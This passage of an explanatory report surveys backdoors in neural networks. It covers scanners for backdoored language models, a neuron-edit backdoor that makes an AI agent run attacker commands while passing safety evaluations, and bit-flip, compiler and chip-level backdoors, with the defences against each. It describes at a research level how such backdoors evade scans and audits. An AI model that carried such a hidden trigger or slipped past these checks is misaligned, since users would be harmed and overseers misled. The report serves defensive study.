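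Yu and colleagues ran the comparison to test their own scanner, DFBScanner, and developers generally know best how to tune their own method. An independent team might get better results from the older scanners. But tuning alone would probably not close gaps this large, because the thresholds already favoured the older methods.

### Scanners for language models

Trigger inversion does not carry over easily to language models. The output a backdoor forces could be any text, so there is no short list of classes to try in turn. Tokens are discrete, so the gradual adjustment that works for pixels does not apply directly. Trying every phrase is also impractical, because even a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, which is small by current standards, allows about 33 trillion three-token triggers.

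Two scanners from 2025, BAIT and ICLScan, do not search for the trigger. BAIT looks for the output that the trigger forces. In a backdoored model, the early words of that output make the later ones very likely, so BAIT can rebuild the text from the model's probabilities. It then uses another language model to check whether the text looks suspicious. ICLScan puts examples of an imitation backdoor into the prompt and measures how readily the model adopts it, because models that already have a backdoor tend to be more susceptible to new ones.

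Microsoft's scanner, described in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026), recovers triggers. It builds on the observation that language models memorise parts of their training data, and that backdoored models memorise the poisoned examples especially well. The scan has four steps.

1. Give the model only the marker that normally comes just before a user's message, and record what it writes. The scanner repeats this with 510 different sampling settings. In the test models, between 42% and 95% of the outputs contained the trigger, depending on the type of model and backdoor.
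2. Collect the strings that recur in these outputs.
3. Put each string in front of a few ordinary prompts and rank the strings by three signs of a trigger, described below.
4. Take the ten best candidates and check whether any of them changes the model's answers by more than a set amount.

The signs in step 3 come from the way a backdoored model processes its trigger. Attention sets how much each token draws on the tokens before it. In the test models, attention from the ordinary prompt's tokens to the trigger was weak, as if the model handled the two separately. The trigger also made the output more predictable, which lowered its entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Entropy is 3 bits when eight possible next tokens are equally likely, and close to zero when one token has a 99% chance. Finally, the trigger made the model's usual answer to the prompt much less likely.

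Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. It detected 36 of the 41 models (88%) whose trigger made them repeat one hostile sentence, and five of the six whose trigger made them write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. This is encouraging but weak evidence of a low false-alarm rate, since a scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would still pass all 13 about one time in eighteen.

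The defender needs only a string that sets off the backdoor, not the exact trigger. Some of the models reacted to fragments of the trigger, and in the smallest type of model a single token from it set off the backdoor about half the time. But Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that an attacker could train a model to ignore inexact versions of the trigger.

When tested on the same models, the 2025 scanners performed worse than their developers had reported. For the 12 models built on Llama-3.1-8B, the detection rates were 83% for Microsoft's scanner, 77% for BAIT and 42% for ICLScan, even though ICLScan was given the exact forced sentence. BAIT did not finish within 24 hours on the smallest models. The developers of one of the scanners ran this comparison too.

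People can use Microsoft's method without knowing the trigger or the forced output, but they need some idea of the harm they are looking for. Step 4 used one score for repeated text and another, from a program that finds security flaws, for insecure code. Backdoors that made a model leak data or give bad medical advice would each need a new score.

A later paper, *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), tested the premise of step 1 on a harder case, a model whose backdoor responds to a subject (the Harry Potter books) rather than a fixed phrase. Only one of 512 outputs sampled without a prompt was related to the backdoor. The test used a single sampling setting and did not run the full scanner, so it shows a weakness in step 1 more than a failure of the whole method.

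*Localize-and-Detect* (2026) ran a released trigger-reconstruction scanner on 18 models whose poisoned behaviour appears whenever the user asks for a certain kind of task. The scanner drew out the poisoned behaviour but found no trigger in any of the 18, because no particular string sets it off. It detected two of the four comparison models that did have a trigger string.

A backdoor can also enter a language model without any poisoned training. In November 2026 Microsoft researchers described Lazarus, a backdoor made by editing fewer than ten rarely active neurons in a model that runs as an agent. The attacker must be able to change the stored weights, and the trigger then makes the agent run a command the attacker chose. Pogorelec (2026), in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, reports that the edited model behaves normally in standard safety evaluations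 and that Microsoft has not seen anyone use the technique in a real attack. The model has no poisoned training examples to memorise, so a scanner that relies on leaked examples would have little to find.

The researchers also tried a scan in which an AI agent inspects the weights directly. According to Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026), the most capable agents can identify the anomalous edits. Unlike a fixed statistic such as DQ's average, an agent can look for many kinds of oddity at once. But an agent isn't guaranteed to find every edit. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the Microsoft researchers, said that "no scan can prove beyond any doubt that a model is safe", and that reliable detection requires a comparison with the original weights.

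### A limit on scanning the file alone

Better scanners will not remove this uncertainty completely. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) prove that, under a standard assumption about the difficulty of a statistical problem, no efficient algorithm can reliably distinguish certain backdoored image classifiers from clean ones, even with access to every weight. The proof applies to an analyst who has only the delivered model. Someone who also has a trusted copy of the original weights can check whether the two are the same.

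## Why does a clean scan not cover later changes?

A scanner tests only the stored file, so even one that never makes a mistake can correctly report that file as clean while the running service has a backdoor.

1. A scan is a calculation on a set of weights. Write w_0 for the weights in the stored file and S(w_0) for the verdict.
2. The verdict depends only on w_0 and the scanner's settings. Nothing that later happens on a server can change it.
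3. The server copies w_0 into memory. Write w_t for the weights of this running copy at time *t*. Just after loading, w_t equals w_0, but a later bit flip can make them differ.
4. A photograph *x* that arrives at time *t* gets the answer f(x; w_t). If w_t contains a backdoor, the service has one, and S(w_0) = "clean" is still correct.

Suppose an analyst scans the traffic-sign classifier on Monday, a server loads it on Tuesday, and someone alters a weight in memory on Wednesday. The analyst made no error, because even a more careful scan could not have found a change that had not happened yet.

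Better scanning therefore lowers only part of the risk. Suppose a model that passes the scan has a 5% chance of containing a backdoor the scan missed, and a separate 1% chance that someone adds one later. The total chance of a backdoor is then 1 − 0.95 × 0.99, or about 6%. A perfect scan would reduce that only to 1%, which is the risk from later changes.

In *ImpNet*, Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) apply the same reasoning to every stage of building a model. They map the points where an attacker can insert a backdoor against the points where a defender can look for one. Their example assumes an attacker who controls the compiler, the program that translates a finished model into fast code for a particular machine. Checks on the training data or training process cannot find such a backdoor, because it does not exist yet when those checks run. They also found that defenders can reliably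 detect some backdoors only at the point where the attacker inserts them. For a post-deployment backdoor, that point is the server's memory.

### Three failures and their remedies

A defender can conclude from a clean scan that a service has no backdoor only if the verdict was right, the running weights are still the scanned weights, and the server computes the same function from those weights as the scanner's machine did. Any one of these conditions can fail while the other two hold.

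| What failed | Was a working backdoor in the scanned file? | What can help | What does not help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone altered the running copy after the scan | No | Comparing the running weights with a trusted record, or scanning the running copy | A better scan of the file |
| The scan missed a backdoor | Yes | Other kinds of scan, repairing the model, testing incoming inputs | Comparing the running weights with a record of the same file |
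| The harmful behaviour depends on hardware or arithmetic | Not on the scanner's machine | Testing the complete production system, verifying the hardware, monitoring the model in use | Scanning the file on a different machine |

*Deep Learning Backdoors*, by Li and colleagues, describes an early "live" attack by Costales and colleagues that changed selected weights in the memory of the program running the model, without changing the model's file. The attack assumed that the attacker could already write to that memory. The natural remedy is to compare the running weights with a trusted record, since this doesn't require knowing what a backdoor looks like.

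Comparing w_t with w_0 is harder for deployed models that keep learning, because their weights soon change for legitimate reasons. The defender needs a new record of the weights after every authorised update. Each new version also needs its own scan, because poisoned data can add a backdoor through the normal update process.

If the backdoor was already in the original file, the running copy will match it perfectly and the comparison will miss the backdoor. Scans that look for different side effects are more useful here. The defender can also try to repair the model without first finding the backdoor. Choudhary and colleagues list two common methods, fine-tuning (further training on clean data) and pruning (removing neurons with abnormal internal values). Both change the weights, so the defender has to make the trusted record after the repair.

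### When the same weights give different answers

The third failure can occur even when the file and the running weights match bit for bit. It arises partly because computers round numbers. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives the example of 2^24 + 1 − 2^24. Single precision, which uses 32 bits per number, cannot store 16,777,217 (2^24 + 1), so adding the 1 has no effect and the result is 0. Double precision uses 64 bits and gives 1. The order of the operations also matters. In double precision, 2^53 + 1 − 2^53 gives 0 when evaluated from left to right, but 2^53 − 2^53 + 1 gives 1.

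The model's answer therefore depends on the photograph *x*, the weights *w* and the environment *e*, and can be written as f(x; w, e). The environment consists of the processor, the number format, the software and the order in which the software adds numbers. A scan run in one environment tests f only in that environment.

The differences between processors' results are normally tiny. In *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors*, Möller, Imgrund and colleagues (2026) computed the same sum on two Nvidia graphics processors. The exact answer is 1, but an A100 gave 0.99999994 and an H100 gave 0.99999905. A difference of that size changes a classifier's answer only if two classes have almost equal scores, which is rare unless someone has prepared the model that way.

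Szász and colleagues tested whether formal verifiers would detect models modified to misbehave in certain environments. A verifier is a program that tries to prove that small changes to an input cannot change the model's answer, so it offers a stronger guarantee than a backdoor scan. One modified classifier of handwritten digits had an accuracy of 98.11% in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. All eight verifiers they tested failed on the versions that depended on number format and on the hardest of the versions that depended on the order of addition.

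An ordinary accuracy test run in 32-bit arithmetic would have exposed the 32-bit failure at once. The test conditions have to match production closely. Another of the modified networks scored 0.11% on a graphics processor when it handled one image at a time, and 98.11% on the same processor when it handled ten together. Szász and colleagues do not offer a verifier that solves the problem, and they expect any solution to need strong assumptions about the environment, such as a fixed and known order of operations.

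More selective backdoors would pass an accuracy test even on the right machine. Möller and colleagues assumed an attacker who supplies the model and knows which processors the victim uses. Their backdoor makes the model give different answers for one chosen image on two processors. Success rates averaged at least 94% on every processor tested, excluding two set-ups that computed identical results for one of the networks, and the altered models kept a median of 99.8% of their original performance. An investigator who tested the image on a development machine could therefore see the correct answer.

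Changing the number of images processed together was an unreliable remedy, and switching to lower-precision arithmetic left between 10% and 25% of the backdoors working. Fine-tuning did much better. A single training step on clean data left 5.98% of the backdoors working in one type of network, 0.34% in another and none in the third.

Compilation can have a similar effect even if nobody has tampered with the compiler. A compiler may replace (0.1x + 0.3) − 0.1 with 0.1x + 0.2, which is algebraically equal but can round differently. In *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025) prepared models in which a trigger did no better than random guessing before compilation, and four backdoor detectors found nothing. After unmodified commercial compilers had processed the models, the trigger worked 100% of the time, and the answers to clean inputs still always matched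 the originals'. The scan therefore has to cover the compiled version, although compiled code often lacks the high-level structure that scanners rely on.

These findings help an investigator who has a suspicious photograph and access to both the running and stored copies of the model. If the running weights differ from the stored ones and nobody authorised an update, an attacker or a memory fault has changed them. If the weights match and the stored copy gives the same wrong answer on a separate machine, the scan may have missed a backdoor, or the photograph may be an adversarial example. If the weights match and the two machines disagree, the cause lies in the hardware, the compiler or the arithmetic. A single disagreement does not prove an attack. Chen and colleagues examined 100 of the most-downloaded public models and, in 31 of them, found naturally occurring inputs for which compiling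 the model changed its answer.

### A backdoor split between the model and the chip

In the examples so far, the hardware works as its maker intended. *HAMLOCK* (Amgain, Lobo and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker who helps design or manufacture a specialised chip and can also make small changes to the model. The altered model reacts to the trigger internally but still gives the right answer. Extra circuits on the chip detect the reaction and change the final scores.

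The change affects at most three of the model's neurons. Away from the altered chip, the model assigned no more than 0.6% of trigger-carrying images to the target class. On the altered chip, the one-neuron version of the attack succeeded 100% of the time, and the three-neuron version succeeded at least 93% of the time. The model scanners Neural Cleanse and MNTD detected none of the altered models.

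The zero detection rate is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same two scanners also missed every ordinary, software-only backdoor that Amgain and colleagues used for comparison. Detectors that examine individual inputs and the model's internal values provide stronger evidence. They flagged 81% to 100% of trigger-carrying images for the ordinary backdoor, but did no better than chance on the split backdoor when the model ran without the chip. This is expected because the trigger causes no wrong answers without the chip.

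Testing the finished device is difficult for other reasons. Amgain and colleagues consider it practically impossible to read the weights back from a returned chip and verify them. They also argue that the extra circuits, which add at most 0.1% to the chip's area, are too small to stand out from normal manufacturing variation, but they did not test this on hardware. The circuits could also stay inactive until the chip had processed a set number of inputs, in which case a short acceptance test would miss them.

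The paper recommends tools that verify the hardware and software together, for example by comparing the path data should take through a compiled model with the chip's physical layout. In Help Net Security's *A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight*, co-author Swarup Bhunia made a more practical proposal, which was to verify the manufactured chip and monitor the model's internal behaviour while it is in use. The paper does not test this advice. Two detectors that used only inputs and outputs did about as well as chance on the complete system, so a useful monitor would probably need access to internal values, which the buyer of a closed chip may not have.

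### Why an audit after an incident can mislead

A change to the running copy can also be temporary. *ROBBIN* (Roy, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a backdoor made of bit flips in memory that the server never writes to disk. Reloading the model restores the original weights and removes the backdoor.

Suppose someone alters the traffic-sign model in the server's memory, and the service starts misreading signs. An engineer restarts the server, which reloads the unaltered model from disk, and the errors stop. The next day an auditor scans the copy on disk, finds nothing, and may conclude that the cameras were at fault. The restart removed the backdoor and the evidence for it, but the weakness that let someone alter the memory is still there.

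Roy and colleagues point out that this affects any detector an auditor applies after reloading the model, including Neural Cleanse. They leave open how well detectors would do if they continuously monitored the live model, so they show a flaw in the audit procedure, not that the altered weights are undetectable.

The remedy is to copy the running weights before anyone restarts the server. This is harder than copying a file because the weights may be in the separate memory of a graphics processor, stored as long runs of numbers with nothing marking where one layer ends and the next begins. In *AI Psychiatry*, Oygenblik, Yagemann and colleagues (2024) built a tool that rebuilds the model on the investigator's machine from images of main memory and graphics memory, using the program's own data structures to work out which numbers belong to which layer. The tool recovered all 30 test models exactly,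 the largest with about 94 million parameters.

In a simulated investigation of a self-driving car, researchers let clean models continue learning after deployment and fed poisoned images to some of them. They then recovered each model from memory and scanned it with Neural Cleanse, which identified the target class in all 24 poisoned models but also flagged a wrong class in four of them. A method that could only send inputs to the deployed model and observe its answers found none of the backdoors.

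| Step in the investigation | Time per model |
|---|---|
| Recovering and rebuilding the model | Up to 5.9 hours |
| Neural Cleanse on the recovered model | 82 to 96 minutes |
| Testing the deployed model through its answers alone | 41 to 58 hours |

The backdoors in this simulation came from poisoned updates, and the tool has not been shown to get the same result for bit flips. The recovery step should also work for bit flips, because it copies whatever weights are in memory. It requires that someone capture the memory in time and that the model run in a standard, undisguised software framework.

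### Would scanning again be enough?

Repeating the scan after deployment covers later changes only if the scan reads the live weights, finishes quickly and runs often.

Reading the stored file again provides no new information, for the reason given in the second step of the argument. The same is true of a program that reloads the file for each scan, even if it runs every hour on the production server.

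Scan speed matters because the service keeps answering requests during the scan. If a scan starts every *T* minutes and takes *d* minutes, a backdoor inserted just after one scan has read the weights can stay in use for up to *T* + *d* minutes before the next scan raises an alarm. The table applies this to a server that handles 100,000 photographs a day and assumes that the scan finds the backdoor.

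| Time per scan | A new scan starts | Longest delay before an alarm | Photographs answered in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 days | As soon as the last one ends | 16 days | 1.6 million |
| 73 minutes | As soon as the last one ends | 2 hours 26 minutes | About 10,000 |
| 1 millisecond | Every minute | About 1 minute | About 70 |

Yu and colleagues report that Neural Cleanse needs more than eight days to scan a model with 250 classes and took 73 minutes on the traffic signs in their comparison. Their own scanner, which inspects only the final layer, takes about a millisecond. They contrast these times with an attack that modified a 200-class model in 73.3 milliseconds. A defender needs to limit how long the modified model stays in service, but doesn't need to match the attack's speed.

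The interval between scans also matters because an attacker may be able to undo the change before the next scan. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) problem. *On the TOCTOU Problem in Remote Attestation* (De Oliveira Nunes, Rattanavipanon and colleagues, 2020) studies it in small embedded devices that prove to a remote computer that their software is intact. Each proof covers only the moment of measurement. In one of the paper's examples, an attacker alters an electricity meter to give false readings and restores the correct software just before the scheduled check.

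If a change lasts five minutes and the checks are instantaneous and an hour apart, the chance that a check falls during the change is 5 in 60, or about 8%. Checking at random times would not raise the average chance, but it would stop an attacker from planning around a timetable. Random checks still fail if the attacker can tell when a check is about to happen and undo the change first.

Constant self-measurement would close the gap, but De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon found that it could leave the device's normal programs without enough processor time. They proposed a small hardware component that records when the program memory last changed. The remote computer compares this time with the time of the last authorised update, so it detects an unauthorised change even if the attacker has since reversed it.

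The idea would need adapting for neural networks. The devices in that work have only a few kilobytes of memory, and the component watches for ordinary writes. Rowhammer disturbs memory cells without writing to them, so a log of writes would probably not record the change.

### What a runtime method has to do

Any method that aims to catch post-deployment backdoors has to meet the following requirements.

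- It must read the weights that produce the answers, wherever the server holds them. If the server runs a compiled version, the check has to cover that version.
- It needs a known maximum delay between a change and an alarm. An operator who handles 100,000 photographs a day and can tolerate 500 suspect answers has about seven minutes.
- It must account for changes that come and go. Very frequent checks, unpredictable timing and a protected record of changes each help with this.
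- The weights must stay fixed while the method reads them, or it must work from a single consistent copy. Otherwise an attacker could move or undo a change partway through the check.
- The checking program and its trusted record must be out of reach of anyone who can alter the weights. De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon assume that an attacker controls all the ordinary software on the device, so they keep the secret key where only protected, unchangeable code can use it.
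- It must distinguish authorised updates from other changes, and each update needs a new record and a new scan.
- After an alarm, it must save the running weights, the recent inputs and the details of the hardware and software before anyone reloads the model.
- Its running cost and false alarms must be low enough that the operator leaves it switched on.
- It needs some test of the model's behaviour on the production system as well as of its weights, because a backdoor that was in the file from the start, or one that depends on the chip, leaves the running weights identical to the trusted record.

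## What has been shown in experiments, and what access did it need?

Researchers have repeatedly created working backdoors by altering the weights of deployed image classifiers, and in two studies from 2025 they needed to change only one bit. In most of these experiments, the attacker knows the model's exact weights and can run a program on the machine that serves it. The threat is therefore plausible for a public model on a shared server with vulnerable memory, but much less plausible for a private model on a dedicated machine. There appears to be no public report of a real attack.

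### From 84 bits to one

Rakin and colleagues published the first attack of this kind in 2019. In their best-known result, changing 84 of the roughly 88 million bits in a CIFAR-10 classifier sent 91.93% of images with the trigger to the target class, but clean accuracy fell from 91.9% to 82.28%. On 1,000 labelled photographs, that would mean about 96 extra errors, which a routine accuracy test would easily catch. A less damaging version changed 413 bits and reached 93.23% attack success with 89.09% clean accuracy, or about 28 extra errors per 1,000.

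Both results are for one target class. When Rakin and colleagues changed 150 weights and tried each of the ten classes as the target, the attack's success rate ranged from 80.82% to 99.20%, and clean accuracy ranged from 80.89% to 91.68%. The attack did worse on photographs of house numbers, where it lowered a classifier's accuracy from 99.56% to 73.87% and succeeded 73.81% of the time.

These experiments assumed that an attacker could flip any chosen bit. Roy and colleagues, who tested backdoors on real memory chips in 2026, object that memory does not allow this. They cite an estimate that only 0.05% of memory cells, or one in 2,000, are vulnerable. If these cells were scattered independently, the chance that two particular bits would both fall on vulnerable cells would be about one in four million. For ten particular bits, it would be about one in 10^33. The calculation shows why the number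 of bits an attacker must flip matters so much, though the odds of a real attack differ because attackers have some influence over where data sits in memory.

Li and colleagues list four later attacks that needed roughly ten to a hundred bit flips. Their own attack, from August 2025, needed one flip on models that stored each weight in 32 bits. When they adapted the 2019 attack to the same models, it needed more than 2,000. The one-flip attack succeeded 99.6% of the time on average and reduced clean accuracy by an average of 0.06 percentage points. The loss ranged from 0.003 points on ImageNet to 0.16 points on the traffic signs.

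These averages apply to an attacker who can choose among many candidates, because Li and colleagues kept only the combinations of weight and trigger that had already worked on the attacker's own 1,024 images without noticeably lowering accuracy. A bit flipped at random would be very unlikely to create a backdoor.

Quantised models, which store weights in fewer bits, are vulnerable too. *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip* (2025) describes SOLEFLIP, an attack that changed one bit in these models. On average, it succeeded 98.9% of the time with a 0.0% loss of accuracy.

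Roy and colleagues instead accepted more bit flips. They reached close to 90% success with clean accuracy above 83% on each of three memory modules, using both 8-bit and 32-bit weights. The table gives the bit counts for their 8-bit models. ResNet and VGG are standard image-classifier designs, and the number after each name is the number of layers.

| Study | Models and images | Change | Attack success | Loss of clean accuracy | Access assumed |
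|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rakin and colleagues, 2019 | ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | 84 bits | 91.93% | 9.6 points | Exact weights, 128 test images, ability to flip chosen bits |
| Rakin and colleagues, 2019 | ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | 413 bits | 93.23% | 2.8 points | As above |
| Li and colleagues, 2025 | Four networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, traffic signs and ImageNet | 1 bit | 99.6% on average | 0.06 points on average | Exact weights, 1,024 ordinary images, a program on the same machine |
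| SOLEFLIP, 2025 | Several networks on CIFAR-10, house numbers and ImageNet | 1 bit | 98.9% on average | 0.0% on average | Ability to flip a chosen bit in the running model |
| Roy and colleagues, 2026 | ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 | 70 to 86 bits | About 90% | About 5 points | Exact weights, a program on the same machine, a map of its weak memory cells |
| Roy and colleagues, 2026 | VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 | 201 to 434 bits | Above 90% | About 2 points | As above |

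CIFAR-10, the most common test set here, contains tiny images in only ten classes, so the ImageNet results are better evidence for larger systems. Besides the two one-bit attacks, Roy and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 on ImageNet and reported 97.7% success with a loss of 3.9 points. All of these models are still image classifiers and small by current standards.

### What the attacker has to know

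An attacker who knows a model's weights can work out in advance which change will create a backdoor. Anyone can download the weights of a public model. Keeping the weights confidential removes this advantage, although two findings suggest that secrecy is only a partial defence.

In *Towards Practical Deployment-Stage Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks* (2022), Qi, Xie and colleagues presented an attack that requires the ability to modify a model's weights but only needs knowledge of its architecture, meaning the arrangement of its layers. They tested it in simulations and on complete systems, and it worked with physical triggers in front of a camera. The researchers warn that a computer virus could modify the weights on users' own devices. Many products use standard architectures, so an attacker may be able to guess the architecture even when the weights are secret.

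Li and colleagues also tested models that had changed since the attacker studied them. They trained each model for five more passes through the training data, then tried an adapted version of the attack they had prepared for the old weights. Average success fell to 13.29% on CIFAR-10 and to between 1.40% and 5.23% on the other image sets, but the best combination on each set still succeeded at least 98.89% of the time. A company that privately fine-tunes a public model therefore gains some protection, but an attacker who can try many combinations may find one that still works. Each try requires another change to the running weights, which gives an integrity check another chance to detect the attack.

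An attacker who takes part in training can prepare the model for later tampering. In *One-Bit Flip Is All You Need* (2023), Dong and colleagues trained models that behaved normally and escaped various detection methods. After deployment, an attacker could turn these models malicious by flipping one bit on average. Li and colleagues point out that the flip makes the model misclassify one particular input, so it does not create a backdoor with a reusable trigger. The result still shows that a model can pass a scan even though someone has deliberately made it easy to corrupt.

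The attacks in Li et al. and Roy et al. also require the attacker to run a program on the same physical machine as the model. In Roy et al.'s scenario, the attacker is another customer of a shared cloud or edge server, and the program needs no administrator rights. None of the bit-flip backdoor attacks in the table needs the original training data, so protecting that data does not stop them.

### Why results vary between memory chips

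A one-bit attack may change more than one bit in practice. Roy and colleagues found that disturbing memory to flip a chosen bit also flips others nearby, and that the pattern differs between memory modules. In their three modules, which came from different manufacturers, the share of memory pages (4-kilobyte blocks) containing cells they could flip ranged from 7.1% to 60.9%.

They then repeated Li and colleagues' one-bit attack on these modules. The table gives the results for a VGG-16 classifier with 32-bit weights and a clean accuracy of 93.34% before the attack.

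| Memory module | Pages with weak cells | Attack success | Clean accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (SK Hynix) | 7.1% | 77.3% | 75.2% |
| B (Micron) | 36.7% | 85.6% | 52.5% |
| C (Samsung) | 60.9% | 70.1% | 66.7% |

The smaller ResNet-20 did better on module A, but on module C the attack success rate fell to 66.7% and clean accuracy to 64.2%. These results are far below the near-perfect figures Li and colleagues reported when only the intended bit had changed.

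Roy and colleagues compared Li and colleagues' attack with their own, using the same trigger size and position for every attack. Li and colleagues' method normally lets both vary, so the comparison may understate its success rate. The unintended flips probably caused the loss of clean accuracy, which the trigger cannot explain because clean accuracy is measured on ordinary images.

This variation makes many attacks easier for a defender to notice. Users will soon complain about a classifier that drops from 93% to 52% accuracy, and an operator who regularly tests the running copy on labelled photographs would notice even sooner. Roy and colleagues' attack avoids the worst losses by taking the unintended flips into account, but it still lowers the 8-bit ResNet-20's accuracy by about five points on average, which would add roughly 53 errors per 1,000 labelled photographs.

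The trigger alone accounted for much of their success on module B. It sent 62% of images to the target class in the unaltered 8-bit ResNet-20 and 49% in the unaltered 32-bit version. The flips added 33 and 41 percentage points, bringing the rates to 95% and 90%. In Li and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test, the trigger alone succeeded only about 14% of the time.

The attacker must first map the weak cells in the particular machine. Roy and colleagues assume the service stays on the same hardware for a long time. Moving the service to another machine would make the map useless, although the new machine might also be vulnerable. Restarting the service on the same machine protects it less, because Li and colleagues confirmed that the same cells stayed vulnerable after a reboot.

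A defender can use the same kind of map to keep the model's weights out of pages with known weak cells. Roy and colleagues tested a system that does this. On module B, it restored ResNet-20's clean accuracy from about 85% to 91% and reduced attack success to the level of the trigger alone. The model cannot use the excluded pages, which would be 7.1% of the pages on module A but 60.9% on module C. Roy and colleagues suggest excluding only the worst pages on modules like C, but they have not tested that defence against an attacker who adapts to it.

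### Is graphics-card memory affected?

The experiments by Li et al. and Roy et al. used a computer's ordinary main memory. Large models usually run on graphics processors, which have their own memory. Nobody had shown Rowhammer bit flips in that memory until 2025.

*GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) produced eight bit flips in the GDDR6 memory of an Nvidia RTX A6000 workstation card. A single flip reduced an image classifier's accuracy from 80% to 0.1%. The model failed on ordinary images without a trigger, so this was not a backdoor. The attack does show that one customer of a shared card can alter the weights of another customer's model while it is running.

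*GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) produced between about 72,000 and 377,000 bit flips per gigabyte on four workstation cards with error correction switched off, compared with 16 per gigabyte for GPUHammer. The highest figure approaches the 550,000 per gigabyte that researchers have reached in ordinary main memory. Error correction did not fully protect the A6000, the only card on which the team could test it. The other three cards belonged to a cloud provider that did not let customers turn error correction on.

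The table summarises what researchers and Nvidia had reported by late 2026.

| Memory type | Cards | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| GDDR6 | RTX A4000, A4500, A5000, A6000 and RTX 3060 | Researchers have produced bit flips |
| GDDR6 | A10 and RTX 2080 Ti | Nvidia has not confirmed that they are vulnerable |
| GDDR6X and GDDR7 | Several newer cards | Researchers tried and found no flips |
| HBM | A100 and other data-centre cards | Researchers tried and found no flips |

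The RTX 3060 result comes from Tom's Hardware's *New GeForge and GDDRHammer attacks can fully infiltrate your system*, which reports that researchers tested 25 cards with GDDR6 and found most of them vulnerable. OSG (2026), a research-computing consortium, lists the A10 and the RTX 2080 Ti as unconfirmed in its summary of Nvidia's guidance. A failure to produce bit flips is weaker evidence than a success, since GPUThor showed that earlier attacks on the A6000 had found only a tiny fraction of the possible flips.

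The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* cites reports that GPUThor's method of taking control of a computer could still work on the A100, which uses the same class of error correction. Nvidia had not said whether it would.

None of these studies created a backdoor in graphics memory. That would require changing particular weights while leaving the rest of the model intact, whereas any sufficiently damaging bit flip will ruin the model's accuracy. But Lin and colleagues also used memory errors to gain full control of the host computer. An attacker with that control could change the running weights by ordinary means, without relying on weak memory cells, and could also interfere with any checking program on that computer.

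Nvidia's advice, as OSG summarises it, includes turning on error correction, isolating the graphics card from the host's memory, reviewing which users share a card and watching for memory errors and unexpected resets. The GPUThor researchers go further and advise against sharing a physical card between customers who do not trust each other. The attacker must run a program on the card, so an operator who runs only trusted code on a dedicated card denies them that access.

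### What has been shown for language models?

Bit flips can damage a language model's output without creating a trigger-based backdoor.

Wang, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs*, studied this kind of damage in three language models with between two and seven billion parameters. They simulated the flips in software and measured how much each one lowered the model's score on a multiple-choice exam. Results varied widely between models. One method selected 64 bits per model to flip one at a time. On Mistral-7B, 62 of these flips cut accuracy by at least half. On Llama-2-7B, 63 cut it by between 10% and 50%. On Gemma-2-2B, none cut it by as much as 10%.

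With another method of selecting bits, at least 14 of the 64 flips on Llama-2-7B made the model give the same answer to more than half of the exam questions, while accuracy fell by less than 10%. An accuracy test might miss such a fault, but a monitor that counts repeated answers would probably catch it. Repetition across unrelated prompts is also a sign that the fault is not a well-made backdoor, which would not change the answers to ordinary prompts.

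The damage carried over to image-and-text models built on the same language models. Wang and colleagues flipped bits in the same positions without searching again. In the models built on Llama-2, all 64 flips from the most damaging set cut accuracy by at least half. A company that builds on a public model may therefore inherit its weak points, even if it keeps its own version of the weights secret. The experiment did not test whether the position of a backdoor would also carry over.

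There is better evidence that small weight changes can create true trigger-based backdoors in language models, but most of it concerns stored weights. Microsoft's Lazarus backdoor needed edits to fewer than ten neurons, and another attack changed only the weights for the trigger's tokens. A single neuron in a large language model can have thousands of weights, so these edits may be far larger than a bit flip. An attacker would have difficulty making them through memory errors, but not with free write access to the server's memory.

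Roy and colleagues cite TrojBits, a 2023 attack on transformer-based language models (the type behind current chatbots), as an earlier backdoor inserted while the model is running. They describe backdoors in larger transformer models as an emerging research area and leave tests of their own attack on such models to future work. The near-perfect one-bit results for image classifiers are therefore weak evidence of how easily an attacker could do the same to a large chatbot. A classifier backdoor only has to raise the score of one class, but a useful chatbot backdoor has to steer many tokens in a row without spoiling ordinary conversation.

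### How serious is the practical risk?

Li and colleagues concluded that "the practical risk remains low" because many companies keep their models confidential and getting a program onto the same physical machine may be difficult.

Qiang Zeng, one of the team, later sounded more worried when he told SecurityWeek, for its article *OneFlip*, that the risk is high for an attacker with moderate resources or knowledge. He argued that large companies often release their models' weights and that cloud customers often share hardware. He added that a web browser on a desktop or phone can run both an AI system and an attacker's code.

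The two judgements are compatible if they refer to different situations. A bank that runs its own confidential model on its own servers gives an outsider neither the weights nor a place to run a program, whereas a start-up that serves an unmodified public model from a shared machine may provide both. Even then, Roy and colleagues' results suggest that the machine's memory must have weak cells in suitable places, an important condition that Zeng's account leaves out. An attacker who ignores this condition is likely to cause visible damage instead of inserting a hidden backdoor.

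The risk from a backdoor depends on its potential harm as well as its likelihood. A backdoor in a traffic-sign classifier could cause an accident, while one in a program that sorts holiday photographs would do little harm. Operators of safety-critical systems have good reason to check a model's weights while it is running, even if they think an attack is unlikely, especially when they use public models or shared hardware.

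Johnivan (2025), in *AI Security Threat OneFlip Could Make Medical Devices, Self-Driving Cars Vulnerable*, reported in August 2025 that nobody had yet seen the one-bit attack used outside research. As of December 2026, there appears to be no public report of a backdoor made by flipping bits in a running model. The lack of reports is only limited reassurance, because reloading the model removes the evidence.

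## How can running weights be checked against a trusted record?

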